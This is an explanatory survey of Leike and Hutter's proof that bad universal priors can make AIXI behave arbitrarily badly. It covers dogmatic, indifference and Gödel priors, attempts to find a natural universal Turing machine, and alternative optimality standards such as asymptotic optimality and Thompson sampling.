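# Responses to Leike and Hutter's bad universal priors result, and the search for a natural universal Turing machine

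## What Leike and Hutter proved about AIXI's prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, with the rule that an agent should take the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an ideal against which to compare real systems. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter wrote that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and would probably do so better than any other unbiased agent.

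Three years later, Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike published *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), whose results they described as entirely negative. They proved that AIXI can behave arbitrarily badly if its starting assumptions come from the wrong universal Turing machine. They also showed that the optimality claims made for AIXI either hold for every agent or depend on the choice of machine.

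### The agent, the environment and the prior

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor might supply the reward.

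Rewards over an endless run could add up to infinity, so the theory discounts them by weighting each time step, with weights that have a finite sum. A policy's value in an environment is its expected total discounted reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

AIXI does not know its environment, so it starts from a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every environment in a very large class. These are the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The usual weight is 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The weighted average of all these environments is the universal mixture, ξ, and AIXI maximises value in ξ. As the history grows, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that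 predicted it well.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A universal Turing machine (UTM) can run any program written for any other machine if a suitable translation prefix is added to the program. There are infinitely many UTMs, and the definition of AIXI does not specify which one to use as the reference machine for measuring program length. An environment with a very long program on one UTM may have a very short program on another.

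### Why the machine matters little for prediction

For many purposes this freedom is nearly harmless, because of the invariance theorem: changing the UTM changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates it with two programming languages. Put a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of any Python program, and the result is a LISP program, longer by the size of the interpreter. That size may be large, but it does not grow with the string. (The theorem needs machines that accept each other's programs at a fixed extra cost. A universal machine that requires its input in unary, as a long row of ones, does not qualify.)

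Solomonoff's predictor uses the same kind of weights to guess the next bit of a sequence. Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that it makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. Leike states the bound as about 1.4 times the length, in bits, of a program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 errors. On a machine where the program is 500 bits longer, the bound rises by about 700 but is still finite.

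This is weaker than it may sound. The constant can be so large that no guarantee for a finite stretch of time holds across all machines, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that invariance up to a constant falls far short of ensuring that two machines make the same predictions. Still, a predictor eventually recovers even from a terrible choice of machine, because it receives the actual next bit whatever it guessed, and that bit corrects a wrong guess.

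### Why it matters for an agent that acts

An agent's data depend on what it does. Laurent Orseau had already pointed this out in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, where he proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal. Hutter had met a version of this difficulty in his first paper on AIXI. For an acting agent with a prediction task, he could derive only an error bound that grows exponentially with the complexity of the sequence, because each error was guaranteed to eliminate only one misleading program. He reported a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that better bounds existed.

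On-policy convergence does carry over from prediction. While an agent follows a policy π, the value that its mixture assigns to π converges to the true value of π with probability 1. The result does not extend to policies the agent is not following. If the prior sets the value of some alternative too low, AIXI may never try it, and so never get the evidence that would correct the estimate.

### The dogmatic prior

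Leike and Hutter turned this gap into a general construction, the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. Now define an environment ν with two rules:

- As long as every action so far agrees with π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them.
- From the first deviation onwards, ν pays reward 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".

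Since π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. Next, mix ν with the original mixture:

ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This ξ' is still a universal mixture. Every environment had some positive weight in ξ and keeps ε/2 times as much in ξ', and the definition asks for nothing more. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

Suppose AIXI uses ξ' and has followed π so far, producing some history h. Both ν and ξ gave h the same probability, because they differ only after a deviation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the share of ν comes out as

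½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

whatever h contains. A million steps of experience leave this number where it was. The only observation that could count against ν is what happens after a deviation, and AIXI has not deviated.

At the next step, the agent can continue with π or deviate. Continuing has the same expected value as under ξ, because ν and ξ agree as long as the agent follows π. Deviating yields 0 if ν is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε).

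With ε = 0.01, the weight of ν stays at 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Deviating from π then has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, about 0.0099, even if the real environment would give the maximum reward forever after. AIXI therefore follows any π whose expected value stays above 0.01, such as a policy that collects 2 per cent of the available reward. It may deviate only when the expected value of π falls to about ε.

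A small enough ε makes AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment. Discounting makes the rewards after some distant step negligible, and only finitely many histories are possible before that step, so some ε is below the expected value of π on all of them.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* described an AIXI of this kind that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could try to make it stop by withholding all reward, but with a small enough ε, even an occasional accidental reward might keep it printing. Others in the thread wondered whether the agent was doing anything wrong, since caution is reasonable for someone who may be one step from hell. The agent's reasoning is sound given its prior, but hell is probable here only because someone designed the prior to make it probable.

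Leike and Hutter gave a clearer example of the failure, in which AIXI does worse than random guessing. The task is to predict a sequence of bits, with reward 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one, and π is a policy that gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, far above ε. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half right on average. With the same choice of machine, the passive predictor would make only finitely many errors on any computable sequence.

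The same construction can keep AIXI in any loop of actions that yields some reward, or keep it playing one slot machine out of many. It doesn't stop an agent that counts only the next reward from succeeding at sequence prediction, because such an agent loses nothing by deviating from π when π is clearly about to guess wrong. Hutter had also proved that a Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour if its planning horizon grows without bound and its mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, environments in which every state always remains reachable. That mixture excludes hell, but AIXI's includes it because its class contains every computable environment.

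### The indifference prior

AIXI can also go wrong without any threat. Suppose the agent has a lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter built a UTM that reads the first m bits of each program as a key and flips the agent's action wherever the key has a 1. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of observations and rewards, much as an eavesdropper learns nothing from a message encrypted with a random key. All policies are then equally good, so AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as contrived, since its design depends on the agent's lifetime and it has no program of m bits or fewer.

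### What happened to the optimality claims

The results also affect the measure of intelligence associated with AIXI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in the mixture ξ. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score and the agent use the same prior. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare, though they found the ordering of simple agents fairly stable across natural machines.

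An agent that minimises expected reward has the lowest possible score. That agent is not computable, but a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to its score by storing enough of the agent's first moves in a table. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about such a policy, AIXI also scores near the minimum under the original measure.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. Suppose this prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A suitable universal prior can also bring any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

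A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments AIXI considers. Hutter had proved in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that the policy that is best for a mixture is always Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality had looked like a safer claim because its definition involves no weights.

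Leike and Hutter prove that every policy π is Pareto optimal by constructing "buddy environments" for it. Suppose another policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in some. The two policies must then differ, so after some history they take different actions. A buddy environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the other policy in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even when π is not, because its program needs to store only a finite history and a single action. It also needs only finitely many states, so every policy is still Pareto optimal in much smaller classes of environments.

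*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states a claim that still holds after Leike and Hutter's results. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. This is also true of the dogmatic AIXI, so it does not answer doubts about the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

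There are three ways to respond to Leike and Hutter's result. The first is to restrict the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM). Leike and Hutter suggested that the UTMs behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but they had no general test for a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier tried and failed to find one, and limiting the length of translation prefixes still requires choosing a machine to measure from. The second is to change the standard for judging agents, for instance by requiring an agent to do well in the long run and adding exploration to help it do so, though exploring could lead it into a trap. The third is to accept, as Leike and Hutter did for the time being, that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that holds only relative to a chosen UTM.

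## Attempts to find a natural universal Turing machine

The search for a natural machine is older than AIXI. When Andrei Kolmogorov proposed his measure of complexity in 1965, he doubted that anyone could choose its programming language in a non-arbitrary way. But he expected reasonable candidates to disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. A few hundred bits are negligible for a novel but not for a prior, where complexity appears in an exponent and a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Leonid Levin made this point in 1977. He wanted these differences to be no more than tens of bits, and thought that reducing them to a few bits would take a very explicit idea of "naturalness".

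A stricter definition of universality does not help single out a natural machine. Some textbook definitions require only that a universal machine's complexity values exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Others also require a fixed translation prefix for every other machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) proved in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that both definitions give the same complexity functions. Some universal machines give every string an even complexity, others give every string an odd one, and neither definition favours either kind.

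### Müller's random walk between machines

The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, which he first released in 2006 and published in a journal in 2010, began with an example. Toss a coin a million times and call the resulting string s. On an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, the shortest program for s almost certainly has to contain the whole string. If random bits are fed to U_nice as a program, the probability that it prints s is therefore about 2^(−1,000,000). Now build another machine, U_bad:

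- If the input is the single bit 0, U_bad prints s.
- If the input starts with 1, U_bad runs the rest of it on U_nice.

U_bad is universal because it can run any program for U_nice with a 1 added in front. But half of all random inputs start with 0, so the probability of s is now more than ½. U_bad looks contrived, but the theory has no criterion for preferring one universal machine to another.

Müller noticed that U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad, because it has to receive s as data. He conjectured that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, and he formalized this idea as a random walk.

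After a machine C reads the first bit of its input, what it would do with each possible remainder defines a new machine, which C imitates on every input that starts with that bit. If C is universal, at least one of the two machines it can become this way is also universal. The walk starts at any universal machine and repeatedly moves to one of the two machines that the current one can become, chosen by a coin toss unless only one of them is universal, in which case it moves to that one.

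From U_bad, the walk always moves to U_nice, because after a 0 the machine can do nothing except print s. Getting back from U_nice to U_bad takes one particular run of about a million coin tosses. A walk like this would spend far more time at U_nice, and Müller wanted to use the long-run share of time at each machine as its weight. Such weights form a stationary distribution: they add up to 1, and one more step of the walk leaves them unchanged. With a weight μ(U) for each machine, he could define the probability of a string without picking a machine, as an average over all of them:

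P(s) = Σ μ(U) P_U(s)

Here P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s on random input. U_bad would still be in the sum, but with a tiny weight.

### Why the walk has no stationary distribution

Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an infinite chain of machines, M1, M2, M3, ..., along which the walk can continue forever without returning.

M1 cuts its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If it finds a block of all zeros, it runs everything after that block on an ordinary universal machine U. If it finds none, it prints a 1 for each complete block. M2 is what M1 becomes after reading a first block that is not all zeros, M3 is what M2 becomes after a second such block, and so on. Each of these machines is universal, because a block of zeros always leads to U. They are all different, because on empty input M1 prints nothing,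 M2 prints 1, M3 prints 11, and so on.

Suppose the walk is at Mi. The next i coin tosses all come up 0 with probability 2^(−i), and the walk then leaves the chain for U. Any other result leads to the next machine in the chain, since M1 checks only whether a block is all zeros. The walk therefore passes from Mi to its successor with probability 1 − 2^(−i), which is ½ at M1, ¾ at M2, ⅞ at M3 and about 0.999 at M10. Starting from M1, the probability that it stays on the chain forever is

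½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.2887

So with probability at least 0.2887, the walk never returns to M1. Because the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, a positive chance of never returning to one machine means that the long-run probability of every machine is zero, and these probabilities cannot add up to 1. Müller compared the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

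Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set has the same reset string, u. Whenever u occurs in the input, the machine discards everything before it and runs the rest on a fixed universal machine U. Wherever the walk is, the next coin tosses spell out u with probability 2^(−|u|), where |u| is the length of u, so the walk keeps returning to U and cannot escape along a chain. With a 10-bit reset string, U has a weight of at least 1/1024.

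The set is infinite, and its weights have some of the properties that Müller wanted. The probability of a string no longer depends on where the walk starts. If the set contains, for each machine, another that prints the same output with zeros and ones exchanged, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable, even if an individual machine makes one more probable than the other. But the weights depend on which u and U are chosen, so part of the original problem remains.

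### The renaming argument

Even if one of these smaller sets is the natural one, Müller proved that his method cannot single it out. We can apply any computable relabelling of strings to the output of every machine in the set, as long as each string gets one new name and no two strings share one. If C imitated D after reading certain bits, the relabelled C imitates the relabelled D after reading the same bits. The random walk on the new set therefore has the same structure and weights as the walk on the old one.

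This brings back the problem that U_bad illustrated. One relabelling swaps the million-bit string s with the one-bit string 1, so in the relabelled set s has the probability that 1 had before. A precise rule for excluding this relabelling as unnatural, on the grounds that its definition includes a million random bits, would require a measure of complexity for relabellings, and so a reference machine.

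Relabelling gives a second proof that the full set has no stationary distribution. The set of all universal machines stays the same under every computable relabelling, so a stationary distribution would have to give each string the same probability as infinitely many others, and that probability could only be zero.

Müller then argued, but did not prove, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument concerns encodings. To measure the complexity of the exact state of a gas in a box, we must first write the state as a string. We may list the positions first or the velocities first, in any of many data formats. Any two such encodings differ by a computable relabelling, and he saw nothing that could make one of them correct. This is a strong argument against any method that treats all encodings alike, but it doesn't exclude a method that prefers some encodings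 for an outside reason, such as the physics of the world where the agent will operate.

Müller's later work accepts the ambiguity. *Law without law* (2019) proposes a theory of physics in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next. The theory allows any universal machine, as long as it then stays fixed, and counts only statements that hold for every machine as predictions. For example, it predicts that a computable regularity that has held for long enough will very probably continue, but it does not specify how long, because that depends on the machine. The set of priors from all universal machines stays the same under any relabelling that keeps the order in which the observer acquired the bits, so the symmetry that defeated his earlier project is part of this theory.

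The same solution does not work for AIXI. For any first action, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI take it, so no first action is common to all universal machines.

### The short-compiler test

A more modest proposal, from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, is to pick a reference machine U and accept another machine only if U can imitate it with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter considered also requiring the reverse, that the other machine can imitate U with few extra bits. The test is meant to exclude machines that give very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. U_bad fails because U_nice needs a million bits to imitate it.

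Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler sizes for their own bad machines. In the table, K is Kolmogorov complexity measured on U, and O(1) stands for a constant.

| Machine | Extra bits U needs to imitate it | Extra bits it needs to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, for an agent with lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior, for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

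They objected that the test only moves the problem to the choice of U. Someone who started from the dogmatic machine would use it to test U instead.

The table also suggests that the test fails to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies, a more specific weakness that Leike and Hutter did not spell out. The test does exclude the indifference prior. For an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine needs about a million bits to imitate U, because all its programs are longer than m bits. The test also excludes a dogmatic prior for a complicated policy, such as a list of a million random moves, because K(π) is then large. But for the policy "always choose action 0" with ε = 0.01, the table's formula implies that the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate U. To imitate the dogmatic machine, U needs a short description of the policy and of ε, plus K(U) and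 a constant, neither of which depends on the policy. The dogmatic machine therefore passes in both directions, unless the limit is so strict that it barely allows for a description of U itself.

Tightening the limit on the dogmatic machine's side would not help much either. Levin hoped for constants in the tens of bits, but a limit of 30 bits would still allow an ε of about one in a billion. AIXI would then keep choosing action 0 as long as it expected more than a billionth of the maximum reward.

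Would Müller's ranking have done better, if it had existed? For sets of machines that do have a stationary distribution, he proved a bound on the ratio of two machines' weights. If C needs a extra bits to imitate D, and D needs b extra bits to imitate C, then

2^(−a) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^b

If the ordinary machine takes the place of C and the dogmatic machine takes the place of D, then with b = 7 the dogmatic machine could have up to 128 times the weight of the ordinary one. If a were 40, it would have at least about a trillionth of the ordinary machine's weight. That lower bound is small, but the corresponding one for U_bad is about 2^(−1,000,000). This suggests that the ranking would have penalised a simple dogmatic machine far less heavily than U_bad, the machine it was meant to exclude. This is only an analogy, since Müller's machines print strings and take no actions.

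### Simple languages as reference machines

Another approach is to describe machines in an agreed language that is too simple to hide a bias in. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the reference machine. Applying this limit doesn't require comparing the machine with another one, but it assumes that tables of states and symbols are the right way to describe a computer.

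Several researchers have proposed particular languages. Levin constructed one in 1977 and thought that its constants would not exceed a few hundred bits. Gregory Chaitin defined complexity with a version of the programming language LISP and used it to write out explicit equations describing a random number. As far as Bauwens and colleagues could tell, nobody else has made essential use of either language.

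John Tromp used smaller formalisms, binary encodings of lambda calculus and combinatory logic, in which programs consist of little more than functions applied to other functions. His universal program in combinatory logic is 425 bits long. He also worked out explicit constants for theorems that usually leave them unspecified. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings x and y is at most the complexity of x plus the complexity of y given the shortest program for x, up to a constant. Even in Tromp's language, which was designed to be compact, this bound holds with a constant of 1,876 bits. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues guess at constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, rather than the hundreds Kolmogorov had hoped for. Their guess is by analogy with the few kilobytes that a Pascal compiler took up on early home computers.

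Part of the difficulty is that chosen constants are easy to make small. Bauwens and colleagues start with any optimal machine and give it a set of new 10-bit commands. One command runs the old machine, so no string becomes more than 10 bits more complex. There is room for hundreds of others, and each can perform an operation for which the designer wants a short program. They propose this as a tool for proofs, but it also shows a risk for AIXI, because one of the commands could run a hell environment for some simple policy.

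Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Legg-Hutter intelligence into a test that a computer can run. They accepted that no universal machine is canonical and chose BF, a language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. The test generates random BF programs and uses each one as an environment that reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. Because short programs turn up more often than long ones, simple environments automatically get more weight.

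In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. An agent acting at random scored zero, and one that only tracked the average reward of each action did better. Three versions of a standard learning algorithm scored higher still, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. On shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn, but the others kept their order. Changing the number of symbols, or swapping the positions of reward and observation, gave qualitatively similar results.

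Legg and Veness were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they had tried. This is reasonable evidence that an ordinary simple language gives sensible rankings, but not evidence about dogmatic priors, since all the variants were close relatives of BF and none was designed to mislead. They also expected the choice of machine to affect which skills the test rewards. A machine resembling LISP would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling the logic language Prolog would favour environments governed by logical rules.

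They also considered the opposite approach of building in as much knowledge as possible. They argued that if the reference machine is going to be complex, it should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is as probable in the test as in life. A machine of moderate complexity might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Bauwens and colleagues mention a more recent version of the idea, in which a large language model, which assigns probabilities to text, could serve as a prior that already reflects much of what people have written. They treat this as science fiction, and note that everyone would have to agree on a model and its training data.

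The dogmatic AIXI would stop being dogmatic if it had accurate built-in knowledge of what happens when it deviates from π. But somebody must gather that knowledge and decide what it implies for situations that nobody has seen, which again requires a prior. The proposal also gives up the original goal of an agent that could start with no knowledge of its world.

### The dispute over language dependence

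Philosophers know the underlying problem from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but it takes longer to state in a language that has a basic word for grue and none for green. A universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, so which of the two gets more weight depends on the choice of language.

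Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually reply that the choice of prior eventually stops mattering. Any two of these priors give positive probability to the same possibilities, and their predictions converge as data accumulate, with probability 1 under either prior. This long-run convergence gives no reason to expect that an emerald observed tomorrow will be green. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the choice of prior can significantly affect short-term applications, even though the effect disappears with enough data.

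Another objection to Solomonoff's prior is that no computer can calculate it. The standard reply is that computers can approximate it, for example by searching for short programs and stopping after a fixed time. This reply and the appeal to convergence are each plausible alone, but together they lead to a dilemma, because the convergence result applies to the uncomputable priors and need not apply to their computable approximations.

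The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built one bit at a time by always choosing the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the prior is. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above ½, however many bits came before, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

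Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives probability zero to an endless row of zeros, while another computable prior may give it probability one. After a million zeros, the coin-toss prior still gives the next zero a probability of ½. More generally, if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

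One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but each would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was appealing because it excluded none. A defender can also say that the agent's real prior is still the uncomputable one, and that the approximations are only tools for estimating it. But it is hard to see why that would be a physical agent's real prior, since everything the agent does depends on calculations it can carry out.

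The convergence argument fails even for exact AIXI, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior never collects the data that would prove it wrong.

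## Other standards of optimality in Leike's thesis and the 2024 textbook

Another way to deal with bad priors is to leave the choice of machine open and look for a standard of optimality that an agent can meet whatever its prior, as Leike did in his 2016 thesis. He strengthened the previous year's negative results, then compared eight standards. Only one was achievable, non-trivial and independent of the prior, and an agent may have to take ruinous risks to meet it.

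### Stronger negative results

The 2015 proof that every policy is Pareto optimal covered only deterministic policies, which always take the same action after the same history. Leike extended it to policies that choose actions at random. If two such policies, π and π′, differ, then after some history π takes some action with a higher probability than π′ does, for example 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the buddy environment that rewards this action, π has a value of 0.6 from that point on and π′ has a value of 0.5.

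The dogmatic prior needed a repair. Its original hell environment copies the whole mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π, so the construction works only if the class of environments contains ξ itself. The class of computable environments, for example, does not. Leike instead gave every environment a double, which behaves identically while the agent follows π and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. If ρ is the weighted average of the doubles, the new mixture is

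ξ' = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

As before, the expected value of deviating is at most ε. The problem therefore extends beyond AIXI to Bayesian agents whose class of environments includes some where mistakes are irreversible.

Leike also applied the dogmatic prior to games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The second wins a third of the rounds, but could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. Two Bayesian agents with suitable dogmatic priors will still play this way forever, because each expects hell if it changes anything.

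### The Gödel prior

The thesis adds a third bad prior, for AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI from Hutter's 2005 book. AIXItl considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t steps per action. Along with each action, a program must output a lower bound on the value of its own policy. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It keeps a program only if it finds a proof that the program's bounds are never too high. Each time it acts, it takes the action of the remaining program with the highest bound.

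Leike built a UTM that first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and then runs the program as usual. If it found a contradiction, it would output a value of 2, which is impossible because values cannot exceed 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine's output always matches that of an ordinary UTM.

But Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. It can prove that if the search succeeds, no program's bounds are valid. A proof that some program's bounds are valid would therefore show that the search never succeeds, which would mean that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. AIXItl therefore finds no valid proofs, keeps no programs and never acts, however large its limits on time, length and proofs.

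The short-compiler test could not exclude the bad machine, because the two machines compute exactly the same thing. The problem comes from AIXItl's reliance on proofs and does not affect AIXI itself. Leike also considered AIXItl needlessly complicated. A simpler method is to compute AIXI's expected values more and more accurately and stop after a fixed time. Unlike AIXItl, this method can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's performance if given enough time, but it does not fix the problem of a dogmatic prior.

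### Eight candidate standards

| Standard | What it requires | Leike's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal reward | A reward of 1 at every step | Impossible where no action earns it |
| Optimal policy | The highest possible value in the true environment after every history | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
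| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest weighted average of values over all environments | Depends on the prior |
| Bayes optimality | The highest value in some mixture after every history | Depends on the prior |
| Probably approximately correct | After a known number of steps, a nearly optimal value with high probability | Probably impossible for so large a class |
| Asymptotic optimality | A value that approaches the best possible one in the true environment | Achievable under any prior |
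| Sublinear regret | A total loss, compared with the best policy, that grows more slowly than time | Impossible if there are traps |

Balanced Pareto optimality amounts to having the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence, so changing the prior changes which policies qualify.

Two simple environments rule out a general guarantee of sublinear regret. In one, taking action 0 first leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always starts with the same action loses m units of reward over m steps in one of these environments. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of m/2 in each, which still grows linearly.

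Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the prior because it must hold in every environment in the class, with no weighting. It is also far from trivial, since Orseau proved that AIXI fails it under every universal prior. In the environment he used, one action gives a reward of ½ each time, while another starts a detour so long that an agent taking it gives up almost all of its discounted reward. If AIXI kept taking the detour forever, its value at the start of each one would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its own estimate of that value. But the true environment always keeps at least its original weight, w, so AIXI can always expect a value of at least w/2 from repeating the first action, and it must therefore eventually stop taking the detour.

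AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some point. Another environment can look the same until then, and afterwards offer a reward of 1 forever to an agent that explores. In that environment, AIXI keeps receiving ½ forever instead of 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Because of it, even a perfectly natural UTM would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal.

### Two agents that explore enough

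Leike measures how long an agent must explore by the effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted reward. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, 99 per cent of the weight lies within the next 459 steps. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often. A reward may lie at the end of a corridor that opens at an unknown time, and an agent that turns back early cannot find out whether the corridor is open.

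*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two of the several versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. The paper proves that no agent can meet the strong version, although Leike points out that the proof covers only deterministic policies.

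Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, meets the weak version. When the information it expects to gain by exploring is above a threshold that gradually falls towards zero, BayesExp spends an effective horizon gathering as much information as it can and ignores reward. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one step and checks again. The result requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time, so that exploration can take up a vanishing share of the agent's lifetime.

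Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, began as a method for choosing between slot machines. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, applied it to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
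2. Follow the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon.
3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

If the drawn environment is too optimistic, the agent gets less reward than that environment predicts, and the environment loses weight. A pessimistic environment is harder to detect because its predictions may be correct for as long as the agent follows its policy. But the true environment keeps some weight, so the agent can still draw it, or another with an equally good policy. The higher rewards that follow then count against the pessimistic environments. This is only the intuition, since a disappointing result may be bad luck when rewards are random, and the actual proof uses a different statistical argument.

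Leike and colleagues proved convergence in mean for any discounting, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. The probability of a gap above any fixed size therefore also goes to zero. The agent may still make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become less and less likely. BayesExp may also make infinitely many, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero.

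Thompson sampling can overcome the original dogmatic prior. If ε = 0.01, about 99 draws in 100 produce the hell environment, and the agent follows π. The other draws come from the ordinary mixture, and the best policy for an environment drawn from it may well deviate from π. One positive reward after a deviation permanently refutes the hell environment. But if ε is one in a billion, the agent would need about a billion draws on average before it first tried deviating. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no limit on how long convergence may take.

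When two Thompson samplers play matching pennies, the prior no longer keeps them following a bad policy. They end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, so neither can gain much by changing its play.

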